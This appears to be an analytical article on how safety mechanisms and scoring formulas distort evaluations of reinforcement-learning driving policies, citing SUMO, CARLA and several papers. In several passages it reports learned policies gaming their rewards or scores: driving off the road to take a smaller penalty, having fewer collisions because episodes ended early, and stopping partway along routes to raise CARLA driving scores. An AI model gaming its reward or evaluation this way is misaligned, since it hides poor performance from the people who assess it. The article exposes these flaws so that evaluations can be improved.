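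As a rule of thumb, SUMO's developers accept teleports in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic, according to *Teleporting Vehicle*, a discussion on SUMO's mailing list. Another discussion, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, mentions a limit of 1 vehicle in 250 for a simulation of Berlin. Even that many teleports can matter when two policies have similar delays. If each teleport leaves out ten minutes of waiting, teleporting 1 vehicle in 250 lowers the measured average delay by 2.4 seconds. A better test, suggested in the same discussion, is to change the teleport threshold and see whether the results change.

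Delay is easier to miss for cars that haven't entered the road yet. When there is no space for a new car, SUMO puts it in a queue outside the simulated network. It records this wait as "depart delay", separately from time loss, which starts only when the car enters. *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, also from the mailing list, suggests adding the two. An optional setting discards cars that have waited too long to enter, which removes some of the worst delays.

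SUMO's trip records also include only cars that arrived, unless the researcher changes the settings. The default output therefore has survivor bias built in. For a fair comparison of runs with a fixed end time, SUMO recommends adding up

cars that entered × (average travel time + average depart delay) + cars still waiting to enter × their average wait

Suppose 100 cars are due to cross a network within ten minutes. Under a brisk policy, all of them enter and arrive, with an average travel time of 60 seconds and an average depart delay (the wait to enter) of 5 seconds. Under a timid policy, only 60 enter and arrive, with an average travel time of 70 seconds and an average depart delay of 40 seconds. The other 40 are still outside after waiting an average of 200 seconds. By travel time alone, the timid policy is about 17% slower. When the waits of all 100 cars are included, the total is 6,500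 seconds under the brisk policy and 14,600 under the timid one, more than twice as much.

Queues outside the measured area also affect delay on real roads. FHWA analysed 15 minutes of rush-hour traffic on a short section of the I-80 freeway in California. Vehicles spent about 146 hours on the section or waiting to reach it, including about 100 hours waiting. Travel took 18.7 times as long as it would have at the speed limit, or 5.9 times as long if the waiting is left out. The 100 hours are a rough estimate that assumes a one-mile queue, but any queue of that order would account for most of the total time.

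Leaving out the delay of cars queued outside the network can make a better policy look worse. If the policy lets more cars into a busy network, their delays inside are counted, whereas the time they would have spent waiting outside under the worse policy is not.

FHWA's advice doesn't fully avoid survivor bias. If more than 5% of trips are incomplete, FHWA recommends either lengthening the analysis period or averaging over only the vehicles that both entered and left during that period. Lengthening the period helps if the stuck cars eventually move, but averaging over only completed trips still leaves them out.

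### The slowest trips

Even an average over every trip can hide a few very long delays. Suppose one policy delays each of 100 trips by 10 seconds, while a second delays 90 trips by 4 seconds and the other 10 by 64 seconds. Both have an average delay of 10 seconds. But the 95th percentile, the shortest delay that at least 95% of trips do not exceed, is 10 seconds for the first policy and 64 seconds for the second.

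Hale (2023), in *Addendum to Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI*, recommends measures based on high percentiles, partly because people mind arriving late much more than arriving early. One is the planning time index, which is the 95th-percentile travel time divided by the free-flow time. If the free-flow time is 10 seconds, the index is 2.0 for the even policy and 7.4 for the uneven one.

Hale also lists the buffer index, which measures how much extra time travellers need compared with the average trip:

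(95th-percentile travel time − mean travel time) ÷ mean travel time

A policy can score better on this index by being consistently slow. With a mean of 20 seconds and a 95th percentile of 40, the index is 1.0. If the mean rises to 38 and the 95th percentile to 42, the index falls to 0.11, even though travel is slower on both measures.

A high percentile can also be calculated without making up travel times for a few unfinished trips. If 3 of 100 cars never arrive, they count as the slowest three, and the 95th percentile is the travel time of the 95th-fastest car. If 6 never arrive, the 95th percentile is longer than the time limit. The median would not reveal the unfinished trips in either case. In early experiments for *ParamILS*, choosing program settings by their median running time led to settings that timed out on a large share of the test problems, though always fewer than half.

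## How safety mechanisms change the four metrics

Safety mechanisms all aim to reduce collisions, but they differ in whether a car that would have crashed arrives on time, arrives late or never arrives. Two common mechanisms, a penalty for getting too close to others and a limit on collisions, shape what the policy learns in training. Two other common ones, action masking and correction by a learned prediction of risk, can also change the policy's choices while it drives.

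An invented example helps compare them. A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and is 20 metres from the path of a delivery robot that has just entered the lane. The robot takes 2.5 seconds to cross. At its current speed, the car would reach the robot's path in 2 seconds and hit it. If the car immediately starts braking at 1.6 m/s², it gets there just as the robot leaves the lane. The example ignores the length of both machines to keep the arithmetic simple.

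### A penalty for getting close

The simplest mechanism reduces the training reward whenever the car comes too close to another road user. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the policy gets more frequent feedback and can learn to keep its distance sooner. The penalty applies only during training, so afterwards the car brakes for another road user only if it has learned to.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second of travel, and w points for each second it spends within 5 metres of the robot's path while the robot is in the lane. The car could brake at 2 m/s² and be about a metre short of the path when the robot leaves, or brake at 3.2 m/s² and stay 5 metres back. If it then accelerates back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s², the first option delays it by 1.25 seconds and the second by 2.6 seconds. With the first option, the car also spends about 0.66 seconds inside the 5-metre zone,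 so it learns to stay back once w is above about 2.

Both options avoid the robot. The higher penalty produces a wider margin but about twice the delay. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the robot might stop halfway across, but the penalty for being close applies even when the robot is certain to keep moving.

Penalties can also teach a policy to swap one kind of failure for another. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tried penalising breaches of traffic rules less than collisions. The car tended to drive off the road for the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid the collision. They also tried penalising a short time to collision. The policy learned faster at first but ended up worse than one penalised only for collisions and for leaving the road or route. They suggest that measures like time to collision cover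 only some kinds of danger and may keep the policy from finding better solutions.

Penalising collisions without rewarding progress can produce a policy with a low collision rate that drives very little. *DriveVLM-RL* includes a policy whose only reward signal was a one-point penalty for each collision. During training it collided in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 29.3% for a policy whose reward also covered speed, lane position and smooth steering. But the penalty-only policy drove an average of just 14 metres per episode, while the other drove 561. Dividing collisions by distance gives about 5.9 collisions per kilometre for the penalty-only policy and 0.5 for the other. The paper's own figures are even further apart, at 131 and 2.7, perhaps because it averages the rates of individual episodes.

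The first policy probably avoided collisions because many of its episodes ended early. An episode also ended if the car drifted more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, and this policy lost no points for drifting. The paper concludes instead that the policy learned to avoid collisions by barely moving, but that is hard to reconcile with its average speed of 15 km/h, at which a car covers 14 metres in under three and a half seconds.

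### A limit on collisions

With a fixed penalty, the researcher has to guess how many points a collision should cost. A constraint lets them choose an acceptable number of collisions instead, and the training process adjusts the cost to match. The policy is trained to maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

If each collision counts as a cost of 1, λ is the price of a collision in points. It is called a Lagrange multiplier, after the mathematician who introduced the technique. At regular intervals, the training program updates it:

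λ ← λ + η × (average cost − limit)

Here η sets how fast the penalty λ changes, and λ can't fall below zero. Suppose the limit is collisions on 1% of trips, λ is 20 and η is 50. If the policy collides on 5% of trips, λ rises by 2 to 22. It keeps rising while the collision rate is above 1% and falls when the rate is below that.

Suppose the car could swerve around the robot instead of waiting. Swerving would save 3 seconds, worth 3 points, but carry a 10% risk of a collision. When λ is 20, the expected collision penalty is only 2 points, so swerving scores higher. Once λ passes 30, the car learns to wait. As with a fixed penalty, nothing checks the finished policy's actions. The limit also applies to the average over many trips, so a policy can meet it and still hit this robot.

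A car that never sets off also satisfies the limit, so the unfinished rate needs checking too. Li, Kooij and Spaan compared five methods of this kind in SMARTS, a driving simulator. In one task, the car had 60 seconds to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and reach its goal. They tested each method on 2,000 trips. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three, assuming each trip had only one outcome.

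| Method | Collisions | Off the road or wrong way | Timeouts | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 | 99 | 0 | 1,570 |
| SACLag | 194 | 2 | 2 | 1,802 |
| CAL | 186 | 7 | 1 | 1,806 |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 | 3 | 887 | 1,013 |
| COX-Q (their own) | 99 | 4 | 0 | 1,897 |

TQC-ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same collision rate, but TQC-ORAC ran out of time on 44% of its trips and COX-Q on none. TQC-ORAC therefore had more collisions per 100 arrivals, 9.6 compared with 5.2 for COX-Q.

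The two methods differ mainly in how they try out new actions in training. When a change that increases the reward would also increase the danger, COX-Q looks for one that improves both reward and safety, or at least makes neither worse. Li, Kooij and Spaan credit this for the lack of timeouts. COX-Q also had fewer timeouts and collisions at an intersection and a T-junction, which supports their explanation. But they trained each method only once on these tasks, so part of the gap could be luck.

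None of the five methods came close to the limit in the overtaking task. Each collision counted as 10 points and the limit was 0.01 points per trip, or roughly one collision per 1,000 trips. COX-Q had about 50 per 1,000. The researchers set the limit very low so that the policy would stay above it throughout training. They note that other cars in this simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid.

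### Action masking

Action masking removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses one. A program predicts the result of each available action and forbids those that would lead to a collision. The version Song and Zhang tested uses constant-velocity prediction, which assumes that road users keep their current speed and direction.

Suppose the car can brake at 4 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s², and chooses again every half second. Holding or accelerating would hit the robot, so the mask allows only braking. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 8 m/s with 15.5 metres to go. If it held that speed, it would still arrive slightly too early, so it has to brake again. After a full second, it is travelling at 6 m/s with 12 metres to go, and all three actions are safe. If it accelerates immediately, it passes just behind the robot and loses only 0.6 seconds.

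With an accurate prediction, then, a mask needn't cost much time. It was quicker here than either option under the proximity penalty because it left almost no margin. The trouble starts when the prediction is wrong:

- If the robot is rolling towards the road but will stop at the kerb, the constant-velocity prediction puts it in the lane, and the car brakes for nothing.
- If the robot is standing at the kerb, the prediction keeps it there, and the mask allows the car to continue at full speed. Should the robot set off when the car is 10 metres away, braking at 4 m/s² won't stop the car in time, because it needs 12.5 metres.
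- If the robot has a mask too, both may stop. Each then sees that the other is stationary and predicts that it will stay there, so both may start again at the same moment and have to brake again.

A mask also needs a fallback for when every action looks dangerous. Bouton and colleagues' policy takes the safest action available. The car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* instead holds its speed and lane, which may be reasonable on a highway with cars close in front and behind but would be a poor choice with a robot ahead. Song and Zhang don't say what their masked policy does.

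*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of earlier work, is more positive about masking, concluding that it consistently speeds up learning, enforces safety and makes policies more robust. In one of its examples, Guo and colleagues' method for junctions without traffic lights beat other algorithms on both success rate and average speed. However, that method also used an attention module to pick out the most important vehicles. Attention alone cut collisions from 20.4% to 4.8% in Leng and colleagues' left-turn tests, so masking may explain only part of the method's advantage. The review also says there was no known study comparing masks that respond to the car's current situation in a realistic driving simulator.

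### Correction by a learned prediction

Song and Zhang's own method, differentiable model predictive safety (DMPS), adjusts an action instead of forbidding it. The policy first proposes an action a, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. One neural network predicts how the situation will develop over the next ten steps, which is one second. A second network, called the critic, rates the danger at each step, and the highest rating becomes the action's risk, C(a). The program then calculates how the risk would change if the action changed slightly, and moves the action in the safer direction:

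new action = a − α × dC/da

The constant α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², each extra 1 m/s² adds 0.5 to the risk, and α is 1. The car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s². A mask with only a few actions to choose from might have made the car brake.

A single correction doesn't guarantee that the new action is safe. In the robot example, the car is 2 seconds from the collision, so a one-second prediction doesn't yet include it. If the car continues at 10 m/s for another second, it will be 10 metres away and will need to brake at about 4.4 m/s² to let the robot clear the lane. Braking at 1.6 m/s² would have been enough a second earlier.

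Song and Zhang suggest that a one-second prediction lets a car brake early at perhaps 1 m/s² instead of later at 4 m/s². But a car that first reacts one second before reaching the robot can stop at 1 m/s² only if it is going no faster than 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. Song and Zhang also report that trained cars began slowing well before a conflict became critical. Either the policy learned to slow down early, or the critic learned to rate the approach to a robot as dangerous before a collision appeared in the prediction.

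Prediction can also help a policy without correcting its actions. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained a network to estimate how many steps remained, up to 60, before the car would crash or leave the road. They gave this estimate to the policy as an extra input. In the robot example, the input would show that a collision was likely in about 2 seconds.

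They added the prediction to five methods that limit collisions, and tested each on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's driving data and 1,000 from nuPlan. They measured safety by a cost that covered both crashes and leaving the road. In the ten comparisons, the results went in every possible direction:

| Effect of adding the prediction | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Lower cost, higher success rate | 4 |
| Lower cost, lower success rate | 3 |
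| Higher cost, higher success rate | 2 |
| Higher cost, lower success rate | 1 |

Even for the same method, the changes could differ between datasets. For a version of proximal policy optimisation with a Lagrange multiplier, the average cost fell from 2.03 to 1.54 on the Waymo scenarios and the success rate rose from 81% to 90%. On nuPlan, the cost fell from 1.57 to 1.15, but the success rate also fell, from 72% to 66%. The trips counted as successes may include some bad driving. On the Waymo scenarios, the improved policy reached its destination in 90% of trips and left the road in 14%, so at least 4% of trips did both.

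### Song and Zhang's comparison

Song and Zhang compared three of the four mechanisms, all except the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, at their simulated junction with up to 10 cars and 15 robots. All the policies use MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation that trains many road users together. The last two columns aren't in the paper but come from subtraction, which assumes that all the rates have the same denominator.

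| Method | Collisions | Vehicle-robot collisions | Success | Average delay | Other collisions | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAPPO | 18.5% | 12.1% | 25.4% | 12.5 s | 6.4% | 56.1% |
| Proximity penalty | 11.2% | 6.8% | 52.3% | 14.8 s | 4.4% | 36.5% |
| Action masking | 7.1% | 3.5% | 61.5% | 18.2 s | 3.6% | 31.4% |
| Predictive correction | 4.8% | 2.9% | 81.6% | 14.2 s | 1.9% | 13.6% |

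Predictive correction had the fewest collisions and the highest success rate, and it did much better than masking on all four metrics. Its collision rate was still about 1 in 21, so Song and Zhang's claim that it "virtually eliminates" collisions is too strong.

Compared with masking, the correction reduced vehicle-robot collisions by 17% and all other collisions by 47%, although the paper describes it as particularly effective against vehicle-robot collisions. Masking, by contrast, reduced vehicle-robot collisions by 49% and other collisions by 18% compared with the proximity penalty.

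The way each method predicts movement may explain this. The robots are slow and follow fixed paths, so assuming they keep going at the same speed is often accurate. Cars turn, brake and accelerate much more, so a learned prediction has more room to improve on that assumption. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The "other" collisions may also include some between two robots.

Moving from masking to correction raised the success rate by 20.1 percentage points, with 17.8 points coming from fewer unfinished trips and 2.3 from fewer collisions. Song and Zhang call masking "overly conservative" and say that it often made road users stop when slowing down would have been enough. Masking's delay of 18.2 seconds fits that description, but they don't report how often road users stopped. Masking still left fewer trips unfinished than the proximity penalty did.

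Plain MAPPO crashed most often and also had the most unfinished trips. Crashed cars may have blocked the junction for everyone behind them. Or a crash may have ended the whole run, as seems to have happened in training, and cut short the trips of road users who weren't involved. Timid driving is unlikely to explain the unfinished trips.

### The method with the shortest delay

Plain MAPPO appears to be the fastest method, with an average delay of 12.5 seconds. If the average covers only completed trips, it leaves out three quarters of plain MAPPO's trips but only 18% of those under predictive correction. Charging 60 seconds for every trip that didn't succeed gives a very different result:

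mean delay = success rate × reported delay + (1 − success rate) × 60

| Method | Reported delay | With a 60-second charge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MAPPO | 12.5 s | 47.9 s |
| Proximity penalty | 14.8 s | 36.4 s |
| Action masking | 18.2 s | 34.3 s |
| Predictive correction | 14.2 s | 22.6 s |

Plain MAPPO, which appeared to be the fastest method, now comes last. The 60-second charge is arbitrary, but plain MAPPO comes last with any charge above about 22 seconds, and predictive correction comes first with any charge above about 15 seconds. The order of the other two methods is less certain, because masking ranks above the proximity penalty only if the charge is above about 38 seconds.

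The 60 seconds also apply to crashes, and a higher charge for those would put plain MAPPO even further behind.

### Which part of the correction helps

Song and Zhang also tested their method with parts removed. One version assessed only the present danger, without predicting ahead. Another kept the prediction but replaced the calculated correction with a fixed one. The unfinished rates are again calculated by subtraction.

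| Version | Collisions | Success | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 9.2% | 51.6% | 39.2% |
| With prediction and a fixed push | 6.1% | 68.4% | 25.5% |
| Full method | 4.8% | 81.6% | 13.6% |

Replacing the fixed push with the calculated correction reduced collisions by 1.3 percentage points and raised success by 13.2 points, so its main benefit was helping road users finish their trips. That makes sense if the fixed push was often stronger than necessary. Someone who looked only at collisions would miss about nine tenths of the gain in success.

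Prediction seems to matter even more. Without it, the method had more collisions and fewer successes than masking, which looks ahead, though crudely. The paper doesn't give delays or vehicle-robot collisions for these versions, so it isn't clear whether the full method also reduced either.

### What the paper leaves undefined

Song and Zhang don't state the denominators of their percentages. A collision rate of 4.8% could mean that 4.8% of runs contained a collision or that 4.8% of road users were in one. If each run with a collision involved two road users, the first reading would mean that only about 0.4% of road users were in a collision in full runs with 10 cars and 15 robots. The second would mean 12.5 times as many. If the rates have different denominators, the unfinished rates and the adjusted delays above are wrong.

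The paper also doesn't define delay. It could mean time lost compared with an empty road, or time spent waiting. The average could cover completed trips or all trips, and cars alone or cars and robots together. Robots can make up 60% of the road users, so including them could change the average considerably.

The number of test episodes is also missing, as is the meaning of the ± figures. The collision rates are 7.1 ± 1.3% with masking and 4.8 ± 0.8% with correction. If the ± figures are standard errors, the difference is only about 1.5 times its own standard error, and chance could easily produce it. If they are standard deviations across several training runs, the evidence could be much stronger. The difference in success rates, 61.5 ± 2.6% against 81.6 ± 2.2%, is convincing either way.

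The methods may also differ in more than their safety mechanism. According to the paper, each agent's reward includes a penalty for small distances to others. If that applies to plain MAPPO, it isn't clear what the separate proximity-penalty method adds. If it applies only to the paper's own method, part of that method's advantage over masking may come from the penalty. Masking also works on a list of separate actions, whereas the cars and robots otherwise choose from a continuous range. A short list could cause abrupt stops even with perfect predictions. A fairer test would give masking the same reward and learned predictions as the correction.

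### Fewer crashes and fewer completed manoeuvres

Other studies confirm that a safety mechanism can prevent crashes without helping the car complete its task. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a car tries to join a platoon, a group of automated cars driving close together. A safety check allowed it to change lanes only if the time to collision with the relevant cars was at least 2 seconds. Collisions fell almost to zero, but the car abandoned the maneuver instead. This is a good trade-off because a car that doesn't join can carry on in its lane, though abandoning a maneuver halfway across a junction would be much worse.

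*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* has a more extreme example. The car had to move into the next lane of a simulated highway and then take an exit. The researchers tested each method on 10 sets of 100 episodes.

| Method | Episodes without a collision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 40.0% | 0.0% |
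| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Checks actions and takes the best safe one | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| The paper's own method | 100% | 80.2% |

The rule-based driver avoided nearly all collisions, but the car took the exit only about once in 1,000 episodes. The driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which in its basic form doesn't change lanes, so the car would probably drive past the exit rather than get stuck.

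The fourth method is close to action masking. It tries actions in order of their estimated value and takes the first one that passes a safety check. In at least 57% of its episodes, the vehicle neither collided nor took the exit. The paper's own method also forbids unsafe actions, but it has separate networks for different sets of permitted actions, so each network learns to choose among the actions in its set. It also has a reward that tracks the stages of the task. Either difference could explain why it succeeded almost twice as often.

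The Lagrange multiplier method avoided collisions in 96.9% of episodes on a two-lane road, so its poor result doesn't show that limits on collisions are ineffective in general. Methods like this are sensitive to their settings, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with.

In a separate merging task, the rule-based takeover succeeded in 89.3% of episodes, but only 48.2% were collision-free. If both figures describe the same episodes, at least 41.1% of episodes counted as successes despite a collision. Subtracting the collision and success rates from 100% would then give a negative unfinished rate.

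### When safety costs time

Safety mechanisms can cause only a small delay. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts with soft actor-critic controlling a car that is merging onto a highway, then adds mechanisms one at a time. The first is a Lagrange multiplier. The second is a shield, which checks the chosen action for a predicted collision and usually replaces a dangerous one with braking. The third is multi-step learning, which makes the policy learn from several steps at a time and is meant to improve its estimates of what each action leads to. These are the results for 400 test episodes in dense traffic.

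| Version | Collisions | Success | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 1.0% | 94.5% | 11.59 s |
| With a Lagrange multiplier | 0.3% | 97.2% | 12.08 s |
| With a shield as well | 1.0% | 98.3% | 12.33 s |
| With multi-step learning as well | 0.3% | 99.0% | 11.87 s |

The multiplier and shield together added 0.74 seconds to the merge, and multi-step learning recovered 0.46 seconds of that. Better learning can therefore offset some of the delay that safety mechanisms add.

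The shield appears to have raised the collision rate from 0.3% to 1.0%, but the difference is about three crashes in 400 episodes. Both mechanisms had a clearer effect on a broader measure of danger, which also covers predicted collisions and bad decisions. Its average fell from 0.44 to 0.23 with the multiplier and to 0.02 with the shield. A merge counted as a success only if its total on this measure stayed below 0.5, so the higher success rates partly reflect less risky driving rather than more arrivals.

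In light traffic, the full method added 0.14 seconds to the average merge and raised the success rate only from 99.2% to 99.3%. Standard soft actor-critic already merged well there, so the safety mechanisms had little to improve.

Preventing crashes can also increase throughput. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tests filters that adjust an action when it would take a car outside a set of safe states. The filters that eliminated collisions raised throughput from 0.87 vehicles per second to between 1.18 and 1.21, a gain of about 36% to 39%, because more cars reached their exits.

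The researchers deliberately used poorly trained, unsafe policies to challenge the filters, so a filter on a competent policy would probably bring a smaller gain. A safety mechanism is most likely to save time where crashes prevent many cars from arriving. Where crashes are rare, as they were in the light merging traffic, it can help few additional cars arrive, and any unnecessary braking adds delay.

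## Combining the metrics into one score

If one policy crashes less and another arrives more often, researchers can rank them with a single score, but only after deciding how many arrivals a crash should cancel out. The simplest score makes that number visible:

score = arrivals − w × collisions

In the opening example, the bold policy had 90 arrivals and 8 collisions in 100 left turns, and the timid one had 30 and 3. The bold policy scores higher if the collision weight w is below 12, and the timid one if it is above. Whether a crash is worse than 12 cars stuck at a junction depends largely on how severe the crash is, which neither count includes. Driving benchmarks use more elaborate scores, but each of them also sets how much a collision counts relative to other outcomes, often without anyone stating it.

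### CARLA's driving score

Researchers who test policies in the CARLA simulator usually report its driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the version that its public competition used until March 2025. The penalty factor starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a coefficient.

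| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Staying blocked in a traffic situation for four minutes | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic also lowers the score. The program checks this each time the car completes a quarter of the route, and the coefficient can be as low as 0.70. Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards the score. A route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 seconds.

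Suppose a car hits another vehicle, runs a red light and gets stuck after 80% of its route. Its score is

80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6

If the car had hit a pedestrian instead of a vehicle, the score would be 28.0, a small difference for a much worse crash. Hitting a vehicle and running a stop sign (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48) lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian (0.50). The coefficients are also the same at any impact speed.

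CARLA scores each route and then averages the scores, so readers can't calculate the final score from the average completion and the average penalty factor. A car that completes all of one route with a penalty factor of 0.2 and a fifth of another with a factor of 1 scores 20 on both. Multiplying its average completion (60%) by its average penalty factor (0.6) would give 36.

### Why it paid to stop early

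Until 2025, a car could get a higher driving score by parking a short way into a long route. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, explained why. Each kilometre adds the same amount to the completed share of the route, but it also multiplies the whole score by another set of penalties. Let x be the share of the route driven, L its length in kilometres and I the penalty factor for an average kilometre. A policy that hits one vehicle per kilometre and does nothing else wrong has I = 0.6. The expected score is then about

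100 · x · I^(xL)

The slope of this curve is

100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I)

which is zero at

x = −1 ÷ (L ln I)

Driving past that point lowers the expected score. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43 for their own policy, so x is 0.115 and the policy's expected score is highest if it stops after 1.18 km. The formula gives these scores for other distances.

| The car stops after | Route completed | Expected score |
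|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 5% | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km | 11% | 4.2 |
| 3 km | 29% | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 49% | 0.7 |
| 10.3 km (the end) | 100% | 0.02 |

Multiplying x by L gives the best stopping distance, −1 ÷ ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. On routes shorter than this distance, stopping early does not improve the score. On a 10.3 km route, finishing gives the best score only if I is at least 0.907. If vehicle collisions were the only infractions, the car would need to have fewer than about two on the entire route.

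Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this on 20 long routes with TransFuser++, a policy trained by imitation. Since L and I were only estimates, they made the car stop after 1.5 km. The policy's driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it drove no better than before and its route completion fell from 68.53% to 11.47%. The score of a version that hadn't trained in the test town rose less, from 1.08 to 3.73.

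The formula is only approximate. For a car that completes 68.53% of the route, it predicts a score of about 0.2, but the actual score was 0.96, probably because a few routes with unusually few infractions raised the average. The formula also leaves out a second advantage of the stopped car, which should have avoided the penalty for slow driving because it never completed a quarter of the route.

None of the best entries in the competition completed more than 18.1% of the test routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them used some form of early stopping, deliberately or not. Some of the cars may have just got stuck, but even then, stopping early lowered their scores little. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose policy won the 2024 competition, acknowledge in *SimLingo* that policies at that level scored lower when they completed more of the route.

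### The revised formula

In March 2025, CARLA changed the penalty. According to CARLA, entrants had figured out that they could score best by ending the simulation partway, and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new rule:

penalty factor = 1 ÷ (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of infractions of each type, and c₁, c₂ and so on are their coefficients. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. It is 0.4 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle or staying blocked for four minutes, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Slow driving adds at most 0.4 at each check.

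The car in the earlier example, which completed 80% of its route with one vehicle collision and one red-light violation, now scores 80 ÷ 2.1, or 38.1. The two rules give similar scores for one infraction but very different scores for many, as these examples for a completed route show.

| Vehicle collisions | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
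| 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

If infractions occur evenly along the route, with their coefficients adding up to k per kilometre, the expected score is now about

100x ÷ (1 + kLx)

This score always rises as the policy completes more of the route, so stopping early no longer improves it. But it rises very slowly for a policy that crashes often. With 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre on a 12.4 km route, the score is 6.1 at the halfway point and 6.5 at the end, despite about ten more collisions in the second half. Only the sum in the denominator is linear, although CARLA describes the new penalty itself as linear. On a completed route, the first vehicle collision lowers the score by 41 points and the tenth lowers it by about one.

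Stopping can still raise the expected score when the danger is concentrated ahead. A car that has driven 90% of its route without an infraction has 90 points. It will have 100 if it finishes cleanly and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle on the way, so parking gives the better expected score when the risk of that collision is above 24%. This incentive seems reasonable, since most passengers would rather walk the rest of the way than take that risk.

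The revised score also depends on how collisions are distributed across routes. If a policy completes ten routes with ten vehicle collisions in total, its average score is 91 when all ten happen on one route and 59 when one happens on each.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found a more extreme version of this in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving. Collisions and departures from the road each have a fixed weight of 25% in the score, and each is counted at most once per run. Cornelisse copied recorded human driving into 32 runs and added artificial collisions. One collision in every run cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but many collisions in a single run barely changed it.

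A policy that drove exactly like the recorded humans but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The recordings contain apparent collisions in about 4% of cases. Cornelisse attributes nearly all of them to labelling errors, but a policy still scores higher if it reproduces these errors.

### Three versions of one score

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, the normalised driving score:

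100 · x · I

This score uses the penalty for an average kilometre instead of the whole drive, so it grows in proportion to the distance covered. It also lowers the coefficients to a fifth of their original values to keep the results in a familiar range. TransFuser++ scores 4.94 if it keeps driving. Multiplying the averages for the version that stopped early gives only about 2, so the correction reverses the ranking, as intended.

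A penalty per kilometre works badly on short routes. One collision with another vehicle on a 150-metre route counts as 6.7 per kilometre, and even with the original coefficient of 0.6 the car would keep only about 3% of its score. Gerstenecker and colleagues use the normalised score for routes averaging 12.4 km and the official driving score for shorter ones.

In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues used the 2.1 formula on the long routes and did not let their cars stop early. They ran the tests themselves on CARLA's public validation routes because the competition's test server was inactive. Bench2Drive uses its own variant of the formula, which leaves out the penalty for slow driving, according to Renz and colleagues.

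To interpret a "driving score", a reader needs to know which formula produced it, how long the routes were and whether the car stopped on purpose. The same version of TransFuser++ scored 0.96, 5.10 and 4.94 on the same long routes, and about 84 on Bench2Drive.

### Equal scores and different collision rates

Even when the formula and routes are the same, policies with different collision rates can have nearly the same score. Koran and colleagues gave TransFuser++ an extra input, a number that estimated the likelihood of a collision from recent video. The first version of this signal was noisy, and they then trained a second to respond only around the moment of danger. The table gives averages over three runs of the 20 validation routes.

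| Policy | Distance driven | Collisions per km | Route completion | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 97.94 km | 1.647 | 39.29% | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| With the noisy warning | 89.86 km | 1.871 | 36.18% | 0.187 | 4.440 |
| With the better warning | 104.29 km | 1.609 | 41.89% | 0.217 | 5.069 |
| With the better warning, retrained from scratch | 111.50 km | 1.583 | 46.41% | 0.199 | 4.881 |

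The first two policies differ by 0.002 points, but the second had 14% more collisions per kilometre. It also had more collisions in total, about 168 per run compared with 161, although it drove a shorter distance. Yet its average penalty factor was slightly better. It may have committed fewer infractions of other kinds, or its extra collisions may have happened on routes that already had many, where one more barely changes the factor. Koran and colleagues don't give the breakdown needed to check this, and part of the difference in collision rates could be chance.

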